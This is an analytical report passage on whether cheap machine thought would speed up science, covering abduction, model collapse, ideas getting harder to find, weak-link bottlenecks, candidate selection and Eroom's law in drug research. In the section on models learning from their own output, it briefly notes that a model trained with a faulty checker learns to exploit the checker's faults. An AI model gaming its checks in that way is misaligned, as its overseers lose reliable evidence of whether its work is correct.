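### Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed version of the objection in *LLMs can't jump*. He uses a computer function to explain three kinds of inference. Deduction takes a function and an input and works out the output. Induction takes many inputs and outputs and works out the function. Abduction starts from a surprising output and guesses at a cause, which may require a new rule. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their design prevents them from making the abductive "jump" to a new theory.

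His test case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, looked like the effect of an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Deduction couldn't supply the new theory's starting assumptions either, since it has to begin from assumptions. Einstein found a crucial one by imagining a person falling from a roof. The person would feel no gravity, and from this Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.

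Zahavy argues that this step depended on imagined physical sensation, and that an AI would need a realistic simulated world to do something similar. He thinks a current model could plausibly have done the rest. Given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, it might have derived the equations. It might also have caught the mistake about weak, static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years.

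The weakest part of this argument is the claim that there was no error for a machine to notice. Zahavy himself says that Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and newer field theories. He accepts that an AI could plausibly find such contradictions by searching the literature, but answers that noticing a contradiction is different from resolving it. That's true, but a known contradiction gives a machine something to work on, and it could try a huge number of resolutions.

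Critics have also questioned the need for a body. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that one documented counterexample refutes a universal "cannot", but accepts that the counterexample proves little else. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment on part of the jump. Each test problem has an obvious default answer, but the stated constraints rule it out and leave one correct structure. Several models abandoned the default. But they were given the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide which constraints mattered.

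*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) also argues that a good hypothesis doesn't prove that abduction took place, because a model may have produced it by statistical learning from human text. This matters for understanding how models work, but much less for the growth of knowledge. If a hypothesis is new and important and passes its tests, it's a discovery, whether the machine reached it by insight or by trying a million combinations.

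### When models learn from their own output

If models only recombined human text, training them on their own output should gradually make them worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly trained a new model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth round, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

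Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The next model can't reproduce a fact missing from its training data, so these losses accumulate and the text becomes less varied. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original articles in the training data, the damage was minor.

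An outside check changes the result more fundamentally, because it adds information that the first model didn't have. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. It makes ten attempts at every problem, a program that has the right answers checks them, and the next model trains only on the correct attempts. About 97% of the problems will have at least one correct attempt, so the next model learns from correct solutions to nearly the whole set, even though the first model was usually wrong.

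AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, learned from proofs that a proof-checking program had accepted. Zahavy, who worked on the project, notes that the system reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Checking has limits too. It can't select a correct proof if the model never writes one, and Wolf and Zahavy fear the same problem with new theories. A model trained with a faulty checker will also learn to exploit the checker's faults. And checking a hypothesis about ageing requires an experiment that may take years, so checking is slow in the same area where Kelly said progress would be slow.

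### More papers and less progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and suggest that AI might slow science down. They distinguish production (papers and other output) from progress (breakthroughs in understanding). They point out that the number of papers published each year has grown enormously since 1900, while progress has been constant or slowing by the available measures. They call this the production-progress paradox.

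They think overproduction may be part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers. As more are published, they concentrate on work that is already famous and are more likely to miss a paper with a strange new idea. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. Making papers easier to write would then do little to speed up discovery, because the limit is how much scientists can read.

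AI may also lower the quality of what researchers produce. Narayanan and Kapoor collected errors in the use of machine learning from over 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which produced a clinically useful tool. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators, cites a study in which scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers and received three times as many citations. The same research found that work using AI had shifted towards problems with plenty of data and away from new questions. (The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive to start with, so the 67% isn't a measure of what AI did for them.)

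More copies of a model might not add much variety either. Persuasion's *the real reason science is broken* describes a study of over 2,000 college admissions essays in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra AI essay did, and the gap widened as the number of essays grew. Admissions essays are very different from scientific hypotheses, but the result is a reason not to treat a million copies of a model as a million independent thinkers.

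Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scientists will keep bad theories because those theories predict accurately. Astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe for centuries by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths, which gave good predictions from a wrong theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say the Sun-centred model won because it was far simpler, but that explanation leaves out an important observation. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon, which the old Earth-centred system couldn't produce. Accurate predictions of planetary positions hadn't shown which theory was right, but this new kind of test ruled out the old system.

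### How good is the evidence for a slowdown?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer five lines of evidence and accept that each has shortcomings:

- Park and colleagues found that "disruptive" papers make up a shrinking share of the total. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Changes in citation habits could explain some of the decline, and the measure doesn't count the paper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, as disruptive. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline comes largely from database entries with missing reference lists, which score as highly disruptive.
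- The number of distinct phrases in the titles of papers stopped growing in the early 2000s. This is at best an indirect sign of how many new ideas there are.
- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. But this compares only the best work of each period, and says little about how much other good work there was.
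- In 1970, about 90% of the papers behind that year's Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the figure was 50%. Breakthroughs may have become rarer, but a growing queue of prizeworthy discoveries would have the same effect.
- Economists have found that it takes more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the evidence is much stronger for falling progress per paper than for falling progress overall. If the number of papers rises 500-fold and the average paper contributes a hundredth as much, total progress is still five times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse already assume in their formula that progress gets harder, so a decline in output per researcher doesn't refute their case. The argument that extra papers obstruct progress would be a bigger problem for them, but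 there is less evidence for it.

Another objection, from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the essay discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it criticises are about very different future systems. The objection holds for the essay's points about errors and software, since better systems might avoid those problems. The limit on attention also applies to human readers, but machines could read every paper and pick out the neglected ones, as Swanson did.

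Cheap machine thought could also make it cheaper to check some research results, especially where the evidence consists of code and data. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find mistakes in published papers, and they have built tests of whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's results. Machine thought would help less when checking a paper's central claim requires repeating an experiment.

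### Contact with a test

Kelly, the critics of machine originality, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry about different failures, but in most of their examples, tests that can show an idea is wrong are scarce. The data on ageing don't exist until someone runs the experiments. A model learning from its own output improves only if something outside it rejects the mistakes. A large number of new papers adds to knowledge only as fast as people can find out which ones are right.

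Wolf's objection fits this description least well, since no test can select a theory that nobody has proposed. But a machine can make far more wild proposals when each one takes almost no effort to check. The case for an explosion is therefore strongest for problems like formal proofs and software with a measurable goal, and weakest for problems like ageing, where a test can take years.

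## The case for faster progress without an explosion

The economists who expect progress to speed up without an explosion rely on two arguments. One is that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so part of a growing supply of thought is needed just to maintain the old pace. The other is that the slowest step in research limits the speed of the whole process.

### When ideas get harder to find

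Economists usually express the argument about ideas with this version of the idea production function, which Charles Jones, now at Stanford, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually infer from productivity, and dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time.
- L is the number of researchers, human or machine.
- δ is a constant that sets the pace.
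- λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the gain. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises knowledge by the same percentage every year. If β is 3, the percentage they can add falls to an eighth each time knowledge doubles.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula is this one, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4.

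The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They compared research effort with its results in several parts of the economy:

- In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth in productivity that each unit of effort produces has fallen by a factor of 41. To keep growing at the same rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years.
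- In computer chips, doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
- In crops (corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat), the productivity of research on yields has fallen by about 5% a year.
- In medicine, the productivity of research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease has fallen at a similar rate.

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable consensus about what such data show, despite an intense debate. But the interpretation depends on measuring progress in percentages. If a team of plant breeders added one bushel per acre every year, its percentage contribution would shrink as yields rose, even though it added the same amount each year. So "harder to find" doesn't have to mean that researchers are achieving less in absolute terms.

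The important number for the growth of A is λ/β, the number of times knowledge doubles for each doubling of research effort. US productivity doubles roughly every 40 years, and research effort has to double about three times in that period, so the ratio is about 1/3. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ at 1 and β at 3, based on Bloom and colleagues.

The ratio is much higher for chips. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives a ratio of nearly 5. Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, yet each doubling of research effort has still produced far more improvement there than in the economy as a whole. A ratio of 1/3 may be a reasonable average, but it would be risky to assume it for a new field such as AI software.

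### A hundred times as many researchers

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and knowledge is growing at 1% a year when the number of researchers rises a hundredfold overnight and stays there.

| Years after the rise | Knowledge (A) | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% a year |
| 1 | 1.6 | 25% a year |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.2% a year |
| 33 | 4.6 | 1% a year |

The extra researchers speed up progress a hundredfold at once, but most of the extra speed disappears within a year. The old rate returns after 33 years, when knowledge has grown about 4.6-fold, which is 100^(1/3). At a steady 1% a year, the same progress would have taken about 154 years. After the old rate returns, growth keeps slowing unless the number of researchers rises again.

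A supply of researchers that keeps growing has a more lasting effect. If it grows 25-fold every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort, knowledge soon grows by a steady factor of 25^(1/3), or about 2.9, every year. That growth is exponential, because the percentage rate stops rising, but it is fast enough to produce MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress, about a 3.5-fold increase, in roughly 14 months.

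So harder ideas prevent runaway progress when the supply of researchers grows for outside reasons, such as investors paying for more chips, but they don't by themselves make progress slow. Someone who accepted both the 25-fold figure and this formula should still expect enormous changes, which many people would call an explosion.

For growth to run away, the supply of researchers has to grow because knowledge grows. Suppose that 1% more knowledge brings η% more researchers. L is then proportional to A^η, and the formula becomes:

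dA/dt = k·A^(1 − β + λη)

The exponent is above 1 when η × λ/β is above 1. If λ/β is 1/3, the supply of researchers would have to grow more than three times as fast as knowledge. In most fields, the supply hardly grows in response to new knowledge. In AI research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of copies a company can run, so η equals 1. The exponent is then above 1 only if λ/β is above 1, and estimates of λ/β for AI software range from below 1 to above it.

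Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to correct Good's argument. If machines do all the research, η and λ are both 1, and β is 3, the exponent is −1 and progress slows down even though no human is holding it back. If β is instead 0.2, roughly the value for chips, the exponent is 1.8 and growth is explosive. Fully automating research is therefore not enough for an explosion, because each improvement must also make up for the extra difficulty of the next.

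All of these examples assume that thought is the only input to research, so they greatly overestimate how much machines could speed up progress in any field that needs a laboratory.

### The slowest step

A research project might take ten months, with nine spent reading, planning, analysing and writing, and one spent waiting for an experiment. If machines did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take a month, so it would be ten times faster. If thinking took up half the original time, the project would be only twice as fast. In general, making a share s of the time instantaneous speeds up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/(1−s). Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

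Economists call the remaining steps "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives computing as an example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric power, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps the country needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

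The time calculation treats the steps as a fixed sequence, but people can often use more of one input to make up for less of another. A chemist with better predictions, for example, can run fewer experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of any other.

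Jones and Tonetti use σ to calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 1/2, this is the same as the time calculation. They apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. Infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. They also apply it to thinking work, which they assume is a third of the economy.

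The formula also works for research. The last column uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that research is 70% thought and 30% physical inputs.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain if a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive | Gain if 70% of research does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 0.75 | 3.4-fold | 37-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The most important disagreement between these economists and those who expect an explosion is probably over the value of σ. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation sets σ at 1, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy. For infinite thought to make research ten times faster, σ would have to be at least about 0.66. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for research as a whole, and it surely varies by field. It should be higher in drug discovery, where better predictions can replace many failed tests, than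 in a study of how people age.

The table also somewhat understates the gain, because it holds the physical inputs to research fixed. A laboratory that no longer had to pay for thinking could spend that money on equipment and technicians. If physical inputs used to take 30% of its budget and now took all of it, the laboratory could buy 3.3 times as many of them. With σ at 0.5, research would then be about 11 times as productive, instead of 3.3 times. The extra equipment would let the laboratory run more experiments at once, but wouldn't necessarily make any single experiment finish sooner.

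### What weak links do to growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put automation and bottlenecks into a single model of the economy. According to Jones and Tonetti, its main conclusions are that bottlenecks may limit how much AI raises growth, but that growth could still explode if AI took over all the tasks of producing both goods and ideas.

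Aghion and his co-authors assumed that automation would follow a schedule set outside their model. Jones and Tonetti instead treat automation as a result of research. In a loop they call a flywheel, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy that results can pay for more research.

They first look at how automation has affected growth since 1950, and find that machines have improved at their tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3 percentage points a year in each sector they study. But if American businesses had kept improving their machines without using them for additional tasks, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. On this account, growth depends on extending automation to new tasks, because the tasks not yet automated limit the growth of the whole economy.

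The evidence for this is weaker than the precise figures make it look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, and they call this their "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. They also label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

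They then simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, the entire economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and gets close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti stress that even this explosion is slow, taking about 40 years.

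The two futures differ because of the same threshold as before. With a ratio of 1/3, growth runs away only if the resources for research grow more than three times as fast as knowledge. They grow about 2.9 times as fast in the business scenario and about 6.2 times as fast in the computer scenario. The business scenario falls just short, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that its growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. A modest change in a few uncertain numbers would turn that steady growth into an explosion, so the model is stronger evidence that the next few decades will be slow than that an explosion will never happen.

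A bigger problem with applying these results to AI research is that Jones and Tonetti assume research uses the same mixture of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation reaches both at the same time. Their examples of work that could stay human for decades include running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building and comforting a patient with dementia at night. These jobs would hold back GDP, but it's hard to see why they would hold back work on making language models more efficient. If machines automated AI research long before they automated kindergartens, the model couldn't predict what would happen next.

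AI research might still have its own weak links. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including human research taste, computing power for experiments, and good data. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback as AI improves. They also point out that AI might become much better at optimising AI software without becoming much better at most other work. Progress might then speed up inside AI companies with little effect outside them.

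Charles Jones co-wrote nearly all of this work, including the paper by Bloom and colleagues. The papers are consistent partly because they share his assumptions, so they shouldn't count as several independent confirmations.

### Machines that search and people who judge

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, study the research process rather than the economy. They divide it into four stages: choosing a question, coming up with an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They think the main difficulty at the frontier of science is searching through an enormous number of possible combinations, and they treat AI as a tool that makes the search more efficient. A chemist can't examine every molecule that might bind to a protein, but a model can rank them so that the laboratory makes only the most promising few.

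Agrawal and colleagues expect the benefits to be uneven. AI already helps a lot with design in fields that have plenty of data, such as the study of protein structures. It helps less with choosing questions, or in parts of physics with few anomalies to learn from. People keep the work that needs judgement, by which the researchers mean recognising what matters in a particular context, weighing conflicting aims and guessing at causes when data are scarce. Experiments and clinical trials may also limit overall progress for a long time.

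They describe the overall effect by multiplying the productivity of the four stages. If AI makes design 100 times more productive and the other stages don't change, the result rises 100-fold. In the weak-link calculation, the same improvement to a stage that takes a quarter of the time makes the whole process only about 1.3 times faster. Their formula therefore gives bottlenecks less weight than their written account does.

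Agrawal and colleagues also use an idea production function with β set to 0, so a permanent improvement in research productivity raises the growth rate permanently. If Bloom and colleagues are right that ideas get harder to find, the same improvement would raise growth only temporarily. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately leave explosive growth out of their model because, they say, such models can produce it trivially. They would already call a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

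The weakest part of Agrawal and colleagues' case is the assumption that people will keep supplying the judgement. They present it as a working assumption for about the next ten years and don't rule out that AI will eventually have human-level judgement. But cheap human-level thought, as this report uses the term, would include an expert's judgement, so the limit on progress would then have to come from testing. Their argument therefore describes AI well as a tool for scientists, but is less useful for predicting what would happen if AI could do a scientist's thinking.

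Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will raise GDP by no more than about 0.9% over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues note that he left out any effect of AI on the process of science, because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. His estimate therefore can't show how much AI would speed up research, though people often quote it as a prediction that AI will hardly matter.

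### If machines take over the weak links too

One reply is that machines will eventually do the remaining steps too. Robots could prepare samples and run experiments day and night, and simulations could replace some experiments. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, and he considers what happens if AI and advanced robots can do every task that people do. But he expects the large gains to arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

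The time calculation shows why the gains come late:

| Share of research time made instantaneous | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |
| 99.9% | 1,000-fold |

Automating the first 90% of research makes it ten times faster, and automating most of the rest makes it another ten times faster. Slow progress so far therefore doesn't rule out a sudden acceleration when automation is nearly complete. In Jones and Tonetti's business scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything and an economy that never automates the last 3% of tasks look the same for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second.

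Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's fully automated economy, even though Cunningham and colleagues showed that automating research needn't be enough to cause an explosion. The results differ because Cunningham and colleagues hold outside inputs such as computing power fixed, while in Jones and Tonetti's economy machines also build more machines, so research has more and more equipment. Cunningham and colleagues also consider this wider loop, in which economic growth pays for more chips and data. It could remove some bottlenecks, but it would work more slowly than improvements to software.

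How soon machines could take over the weak links is mostly a matter of judgement, because the models can be used to work out the effects of early or late automation but not which is more likely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the difference between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's thinking sensible, but expects automation to arrive earlier than he does and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario.

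They also treat every weak link as a job that people do slowly and a machine might one day do quickly. But some research requires waiting, and a robot running a five-year survival trial would finish no sooner than a person. Automation would shorten the trial only if it led to an earlier measurement that reliably predicted survival, and researchers would have to check that measurement against years of data on real patients. This is a reason for doubt about medicine even if robots turn out to be excellent. It applies much less to AI software, where more computing power can shorten many of the experiments.

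### Where the three views part

Those who expect an explosion, those who think that generating ideas isn't discovering things, and those who expect faster progress without an explosion disagree about several matters of fact:

- **What happens to verified knowledge when candidates become cheap?** If discoveries rise nearly in proportion to candidates, testing is a weaker limit than Kelly thought. If untested candidates pile up, he was right about where the bottleneck is.
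- **Can machines produce discoveries that matter?** Wolf and Zahavy expect them to be good at filling gaps and bad at new theories. The economists' formulas count an hour of machine thought as equal to an hour of a researcher's, so they would overstate progress if Wolf and Zahavy are right.
- **Did earlier inventions that made thinking cheaper raise the growth rate of knowledge permanently?** A permanent rise after writing, printing or computing would count against the view that progress speeds up only for a while.
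- **Do more researchers bring faster growth, or only enough to offset harder ideas?** Bloom and colleagues' data support the second answer for the past century, but the number of minds and the amount of knowledge have influenced each other for far longer than that.
- **Does better AI increase the supply of AI research faster than AI research gets harder?** An explosion driven by software alone requires this. It also requires that computing power for experiments doesn't become the weak link.

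## What happened when candidates became cheap to generate

Suppose a chemist has a million candidate molecules, most of them ordinary, and can afford to test only one in a clinical trial. How good that molecule turns out to be depends on how many candidates there were, how much they vary, and how well the chemist can predict which are better. Easier generation directly increases only the number of candidates.

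### Choosing from a thousand or a million

If candidates' quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average, and about one in 740 is more than three. The best of 1,000 candidates is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Generating a thousand times as many candidates therefore puts the best one only about 1.5 times as far above average.

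The chemist can't see a molecule's true quality, only its score on some test. How good the test is can be expressed as the correlation between scores and true quality, which is 1 if the test ranks every candidate correctly and 0 if its scores are meaningless. The candidate with the top score has usually had some luck, so it tends to be worse than it looks. If scores and quality are both normally distributed, the calculation is simple:

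expected quality of the pick = correlation × expected top score

| Correlation between score and quality | Pick from 1,000 | Pick from a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With a test at 0.5, the pick from 1,000 candidates is about as good as the best of a handful. A test at 0.9 does better with 1,000 candidates than a test at 0.5 does with a million, and the weaker test would need about 200 million to catch up. At 0.1, adding candidates hardly helps.

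These figures also assume that the candidates are independent, but a million ideas from one language model probably aren't. If the quality of any two ideas correlates at 0.5, because they share the model's habits and blind spots, the best of the million is only about as good as the best of 2,000 independent ideas.

So a large number of ordinary ideas can include an exceptional one, but finding it takes a good test. Cheap human-level thought might improve the test, since an expert model could read all million proposals and reject those that contradict known chemistry. But the model would still lack some of the necessary facts because they aren't in the literature, which is the problem Kelly raised.

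### When a few ideas are worth almost everything

The value of ideas is probably very skewed. Most papers and patents are worth little, and a few are worth an enormous amount. The consultancy Deloitte counted 54 likely blockbusters among the drugs in advanced development. They made up 9% of those drugs but about 70% of forecast sales.

Generating more candidates helps more when a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Suppose each extra standard deviation of quality makes an idea ten times as valuable, and ideas are picked by a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The typical pick from 1,000 candidates is then worth about 40 times as much as the median idea, and the typical pick from a million is worth about 270 times as much. The extra candidates make the pick more than six times as valuable, although its quality is only 1.5 times as far above the median.

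The better test still does better in the typical case. At 0.9, its pick from 1,000 candidates is worth about 830 times as much as a middling idea. But the averages are nearly equal, at around 2,000 times for both the better test with 1,000 candidates and the weaker test with a million, because the weaker test occasionally picks an extremely valuable idea by accident. With an even heavier tail, the million candidates would give the higher average. A funder who can back hundreds of projects might therefore reasonably prefer more candidates, while a laboratory that can run only one trial should prefer the better test.

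### More molecules, fewer drugs for the money

Drug companies have had decades to find out what cheap candidates are worth. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list how much cheaper or faster the early steps became:

- Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold.
- Testing a library of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.
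- DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find proteins for drugs to act on, became over a billion times faster after the 1970s.
- Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to take at least 1,000 times fewer hours of work than it had 50 years earlier.

Over roughly the same period, drug research became far less productive. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about a hundredfold by 2010. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law is the observation that computer chips improve exponentially.

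Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that American regulators kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while companies spent more and more on each. Counting approvals treats a minor variation on an old drug as equal to a cure, but Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in medicine when they measured it by years of life saved.

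Cheap candidates may still have helped, since the decline might have been even steeper without them. But anyone who had known in 1950 how cheap it would become to make and screen molecules would probably have predicted a great acceleration, and it didn't happen.

One reason is that candidates were never the main expense. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which estimated that work before clinical trials makes up only about 7% of the direct cost of developing a drug. Choosing better candidates could save much more than making that work free, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug.

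### How much a slightly better test is worth

Scannell and Bosley argue that the industry improved the wrong thing. They treat drug research as a series of decisions, in which each test (such as one on a protein, a dish of cells or a mouse) selects the candidates for the next. The important property of a test is its predictive validity, meaning how closely its ranking of candidates would match their ranking in patients. They measure it with the same kind of correlation as the table above.

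In Scannell and Bosley's simulations, raising the correlation by 0.1 often improved decisions more than screening ten times as many candidates, and sometimes offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. The selection arithmetic gives a similar result. With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected quality of the pick from 1.6 to 1.9. Screening 10,000 candidates at 0.5 produces the same increase. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a change of 0.1 as noise but see a tenfold increase in screening as a triumph.

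Adding more tests is a poor substitute for having a good one. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of all candidates are good enough, and each test passes the top tenth. A single test at 0.9 needs 14 candidates to find one good drug, while two tests at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70. Both combinations also let through a larger share of failures. A second test can even make the final selection worse if it mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. Two mouse experiments, for example, may agree because both are wrong about people in the same way.

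Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests may have got worse, even as every instrument improved, because the best tests led to good drugs and were then no longer needed. Drug responses in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human responses well, so researchers found good drugs for those conditions. Once the patents ran out, the drugs became cheap and there was little money in looking for more. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the available tests predict poorly. Those tests stay in use for decades because they never lead to a cure that would make them unnecessary.

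This explanation fits the history well but is still a hypothesis. The simulations show that a modest fall in predictive validity could cancel out huge gains in screening, but they can't show that validity actually fell. Scannell and Bosley concede that nobody can measure validity precisely, because that would mean giving large numbers of untested drugs to people. Their results also depend on the distributions they assumed, although several other distributions gave broadly similar answers.

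*Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* separately supports the claim that early tests are weak. This modelling study estimates that only about one in 200 possible protein-disease pairings is causal, meaning that changing the protein would change the disease, and that 92.6% of apparently positive early results are false leads. A test that catches 80% of the causal pairings and wrongly passes 5% of the rest would produce that figure. This is because causal pairings are so rare, like the true hypotheses from the less reliable versions of Alexander's box.

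### Other reasons for the decline

Scannell and his colleagues gave four explanations in 2012, and weak tests were only part of one of them.

Competition from old drugs may be the most important reason that research spending yields fewer new drugs per dollar than it used to. "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since a new song would struggle if every Beatles record were free. Cheap generic drugs have gone from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. A new antidepressant has to beat all the old ones to be worth its price, even if finding an antidepressant is no harder than it used to be. This differs from running out of ideas, but it also pushes companies towards diseases that are difficult to treat.

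Regulators also became stricter. In the 1950s, doctors could try out drugs on patients with few restrictions. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States began in 1962 to require proof that drugs work, and later scandals led to further requirements. Some of the lost productivity therefore came from rules that made medicines safer and evidence better.

The third explanation was that profitable companies responded to problems by adding staff and money. The fourth was that they overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening could improve a drug's chances of success in people.

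Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributed, and they reinforce one another. Telling them apart matters to the argument about cheap thought because they have different remedies. A machine that designed better molecules wouldn't change what regulators require. It could help invent better laboratory tests, but Scannell thinks companies underinvest in these because competitors can copy what the tests reveal without paying for the tests themselves.

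### What has happened since 2010

The number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that it has since "bumped around flat", though *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes the decline as continuing steadily. Approvals have roughly doubled, but more of the new drugs are for rare diseases and so have fewer potential patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, also found that productivity had stabilised, but concluded that late failures were still preventing a lasting recovery.

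Financial returns on drug research have been erratic. According to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, the expected annual return on research at the largest drug companies fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for diabetes and obesity, the 2025 figure would have been 2.9%. One class of drugs therefore accounted for more than half of the return, as we would expect from a heavy-tailed distribution. Drugs per dollar is also an incomplete measure of research, because GLP-1 drugs may matter more than dozens of ordinary approvals.

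Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. It dipped to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because of a change in how the figures are collected. The pipeline grew about fourfold, while annual approvals roughly doubled.

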